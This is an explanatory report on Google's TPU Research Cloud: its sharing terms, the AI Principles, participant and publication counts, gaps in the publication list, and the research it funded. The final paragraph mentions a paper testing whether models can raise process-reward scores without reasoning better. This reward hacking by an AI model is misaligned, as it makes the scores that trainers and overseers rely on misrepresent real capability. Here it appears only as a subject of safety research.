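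Google accepts open source code, blog posts "or other means" in place of a paper, and it doesn't ask for trained models or data. The wording is slightly looser than in 2017, when Stone ended the same list with "other open media". Stone also expected participants to "imagine a future in which ML acceleration is abundant" and to design models for it, but Google no longer asks for this.

Stone described the terms more simply in a talk on 30 October 2019, *Great TensorFlow Research Cloud projects from around the world*. Stone offered audience members five regular and 20 preemptible Cloud TPUs for several months. They could use the TPUs for an academic, side or art project, as long as it was meant to benefit the community and they shared the results openly.

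On its two pages, Google sets no deadline for sharing, names no penalty for publishing nothing, claims no rights over the results and doesn't ask to see papers before they come out. The separate Terms and Conditions could contain rules on any of these points. Applicants probably accepted them after the first step of applying, because the November 2024 copy of Google's application form has no box for accepting them.

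Participants' main incentive to show results was probably the hope of an extension or another grant. A grant usually lasted 30 days and a paper can take many months, so most people would have published after their access ended. Anyone who had finished with the programme by then had little to lose by not sharing results.

Two participants whom Google profiles (copy of 30 July 2026) mention unpublished work. Wisdom d'Almeida's research on writing radiology reports from chest X-rays made up most of a master's thesis that isn't online. Sayak Paul and friends built a system for colouring images and "never published that project". Both participants shared other work, so Google may consider everything a participant has shared, or it may not check at all.

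The request for feedback is just as open-ended. Google asks for "detailed", ongoing feedback but gives no form or schedule for it. Google doesn't publish the feedback it receives.

In a separate FAQ answer for participants who are ready to publish, Google recommends the acknowledgement "Research supported with Cloud TPUs from Google's TPU Research Cloud (TRC)" or something similar. Crediting the programme isn't one of the five requirements, but researchers usually thank whoever gave them resources, in their own words.

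### The AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, so they weren't among Stone's original conditions. Dean (2020) described them in *Looking Back at 2019, and Forward to 2020 and Beyond* as a framework for evaluating Google's own research and products, so applying them to an outsider's project takes some interpretation.

Until February 2025, the principles listed applications that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. Google then removed the list and relied on broader commitments, including human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

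The agreement therefore no longer names any kind of project that TRC participants are forbidden to pursue. Designing a weapon, which the old text clearly ruled out, would now be a matter of judgement. The change probably made no difference to most participants, who were working on things like translation, protein sequences or image recognition.

Google refers to the principles by name on its TRC pages, without a date or version. The current version presumably applies even to people who joined before 2025, but Google doesn't say so. It also doesn't say whether it checks projects against the principles.

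### How many people took part

Google has published a few counts of participants, the latest for the end of 2019. In January 2019, Google Research wrote in *Looking Back at Google’s Research Efforts in 2018* (2019) that the programme had given "thousands of researchers the opportunity" to use free TPUs. Stone's talk that October and Dean's review in January 2020 give more exact figures. Dean's review of the following year, *Looking Back at 2020, and Forward to 2021* (2021), counts papers instead of participants.

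For each date, the last column of the table gives the number of entries up to then in Google's *Publications*, the programme's own list (copy of 27 August 2026).

| Count as of | Source | Researchers | Papers | Entries on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | Google Research | "thousands" had the opportunity | Not given | 6 |
| 30 October 2019 | Stone | More than 1,250 had joined | More than 30 | 24 |
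| End of 2019 | Dean | More than 1,500 had access | Not given | 26 |
| January 2021 | Dean | Not given | More than 120 | 75 |

The "thousands" don't fit the later, lower figures, which are better evidence because they are exact. Google Research may have been counting everyone it had invited. It may also have been using the word loosely, since Stone spoke of "thousands of researchers" later in the same talk that gave the figure of 1,250.

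Stone added that more than 26,000 people had contacted Google about the programme. About one in twenty of them had joined, but this isn't an acceptance rate. Some may never have applied, and Stone told anyone who hadn't heard back to write again, so others were still waiting.

The programme gained roughly 250 people in the last two months of 2019, a pace of about 1,500 a year. Searches found no later official count. At that pace, more than 10,000 people would have taken part by 2026, but there is no evidence that it continued.

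By Dean's figures, Google had given more than 1,500 people access by January 2020, and the program had led to more than 120 papers by January 2021. That is roughly one paper for every twelve people. Most participants had probably not produced a paper by then, though many of them may have shared code or a blog post, or still been working.

(Dean's 2021 review also fills two gaps in the programme's early history. It puts the free computing power at more than 500 petaflops, nearly three times the 2017 figure. It also explains the coming change of name, which was meant "to be more inclusive" because the chips now supported JAX and PyTorch as well as TensorFlow.)

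### The 23 profiles

Google has published 23 researcher profiles, most of which the participants wrote themselves. Ten are about people who were PhD students during or after their time in the programme. The others range from Arya Girish Manjaramkar, a Canadian grade 10 student, to InstaDeep's research team.

Manjaramkar's team shared its work as a free extension for a code editor. Ernesto Mboana, the web developer in Mozambique, used TRC to train models for two websites, a news aggregator and a site with study tools in Portuguese. Neither profile mentions a paper.

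Google's selection isn't typical of participants, but several of the profiles contain details of the research that are useful for checking the publication list.

### The publication list

The August 2026 list has 502 entries. Google arranges them by month, and the yearly totals are as follows.

| Year | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 |
| 2019 | 20 |
| 2020 | 49 |
| 2021 | 73 |
| 2022 | 75 |
| 2023 | 79 |
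| 2024 | 86 |
| 2025 | 68 |
| 2026, to August | 46 |

The list contains slightly fewer than 500 separate works, because at least six appear twice. *Cheminformatics Microservice V3*, for example, appears under both June and September 2025. Most of the repeats are probably a preprint and the version that a journal or conference later accepted. The list also includes some blog posts and theses as well as papers.

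Late reporting may explain part of the drop in 2025. Google relies at least partly on participants to keep the list complete, and asks them to fill out a form if their work is missing. A copy of Google's *Publications* from 26 July 2026 lacks three entries that were there a month later, dated August 2026, May 2026 and October 2025. But 2025 is 18 entries behind 2024, and at one late addition a month it would take a year and a half to catch up.

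Those additions also show that Google was still maintaining the list almost three months after its application form was found closed.

### What the list leaves out

The list was already incomplete in its early years. Dean counted more than 120 papers by January 2021, but even after years of late additions the list has only 75 entries up to the end of 2020, at most 62% of Dean's count. If the list had captured the same share ever since, the true total by August 2026 would be about 800. This estimate is rough because participants may have become better or worse at reporting their work.

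Some prominent work is missing from the list. Yang Song, then a PhD student at Stanford, wrote in a profile for Google that TRC was "absolutely critical" to developing score-based generative models, a method behind many image generators. No entry has Song as first author. The profile of Amnon Shashua's research group describes two papers whose experiments relied on the programme, but only *The Depth-to-Width Interplay* is listed.

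Google also reports that the Marin project trained its eight-billion-parameter model on v4 and v5e chips from TRC, but no title on the list contains the name Marin. Stone's 2019 talk featured Victor Dibia, who is also missing from the list. Dibia used the programme to generate images of African masks and shared the code and a blog post.

The same is true of newer papers. A March 2026 paper on training language models with "megadocs" thanks TRC but matches none of the five entries for that month.

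A search by title can also miss work that is on the list, because some entries, including ten of the 46 for 2026, give only the authors' names. *CodeTrans* is probably listed this way, as an untitled entry by Elnaggar and colleagues from April 2021, the month the paper came out.

### Entries, acknowledgements and dependence

Counting the papers that thank TRC would give a different total from counting entries, because Google lists only works it has found out about, and authors may thank the programme even if they used its chips for only one small experiment. A search for acknowledgements would need to try both of the programme's names and allow for authors who thanked Google in other words.

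Neither count shows how many papers reported work that couldn't have been done without TRC. Jonathan Frankle's research at MIT is a likely example. Frankle and colleagues had proposed the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which says that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that could be trained to do the same job. They had tested it only on small networks because they couldn't afford to use larger ones.

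With TRC they tried ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. They found that they couldn't cut the network down at the very start of training, but could remove 80% of its parameters without losing accuracy after about four of the roughly 90 passes through the data. Stone reported that Frankle had used at least 40,000 hours of Cloud TPU time and considered research at this scale impossible without TPUs. Google charged $4.50 an hour for a v2 device in that period, so 40,000 hours would have cost $180,000.

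Jade Abbott, a South African engineer who researched machine translation as a hobby, had been paying "an arm and a leg" to rent graphics processors. With free TPUs from TRC, experiments on five southern African languages took a couple of hours each instead of days, in time for a workshop deadline two or three weeks away. For Setswana, the new system almost doubled the previous score on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Abbott might have managed a smaller version of the study without TRC. Abbott's and Frankle's work both appear on the list, where each entry counts the same.

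Some research depends on TRC indirectly. EleutherAI trained the language model GPT-J through the programme. Manjaramkar then used GPT-J as the base for a coding tool, and Martin Müller and Florian Laurent used it as the base for Cedille, a French model. These developers had access to TRC chips themselves, but other people could download GPT-J and build on it without using a TPU, and they would have no reason to thank the programme.

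### What the research is about

Language is the most visible subject on the list. About 30 titles mention BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and many of these papers describe versions for a single language, such as Irish, Nepali, Kinyarwanda or Greek. Commercial developers had less reason to build such models, and there is often little text to train them on.

Norwegian has about five million speakers, and there wasn't enough Norwegian text on the internet to train models, according to Per Kummervold's profile. Kummervold and colleagues therefore used the National Library of Norway's digitised collection. They report that the resulting models perform as well as English ones.

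In biology, researchers have applied similar methods to proteins and DNA. Ahmed Elnaggar trained six models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on protein sequences totalling up to 393 billion amino acids. Earlier methods for predicting features of a protein's structure had to search large databases for its evolutionary relatives. Elnaggar reports that these models were the first to outperform those methods without such a search. Eeshit Dhaval Vaishnav and colleagues trained a network to predict a gene's expression level from the DNA that regulates it, and their paper made the cover of *Nature*.

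The list also includes influential work on image generation. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (June 2020), helped establish the approach of turning random noise into a picture over many small steps. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, by Geng and colleagues (May 2025), describes a method intended to do this in a single step. A standard flow model predicts the direction in which the image should change at each point, so it has to recalculate repeatedly. A mean-flow model learns the average change over a whole stretch of the path from noise to image and can cover that stretch in one step.

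Other participants used the free chips to repeat experiments more often than they could otherwise have afforded. Ruiqi Zhong, at Berkeley, wanted to know whether larger language models are better on every question. This is hard to measure because two models of the same size can disagree on 8% of questions just from random differences in training. Zhong therefore trained each size of model from scratch ten times and adapted each copy to the task five times. Across many datasets, the larger models were worse on 1% to 4% of the questions.

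Google doesn't label any of the entries as AI safety research, but judging by their titles, roughly 25 of the 502 are relevant to it. Several are about what happens inside a model as it learns. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, by Hoogland and colleagues (February 2024), finds that the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt emerges in distinct stages during training. *Reward Under Attack*, by Tiwari and colleagues (February 2026), tests the "hackability" of process reward models, which score each step of another model's reasoning. If a model can raise its score without reasoning any better, training on that score will teach it the wrong thing. The largest group, about nine entries, covers attacks on models and defences against them, mostly for image recognition.
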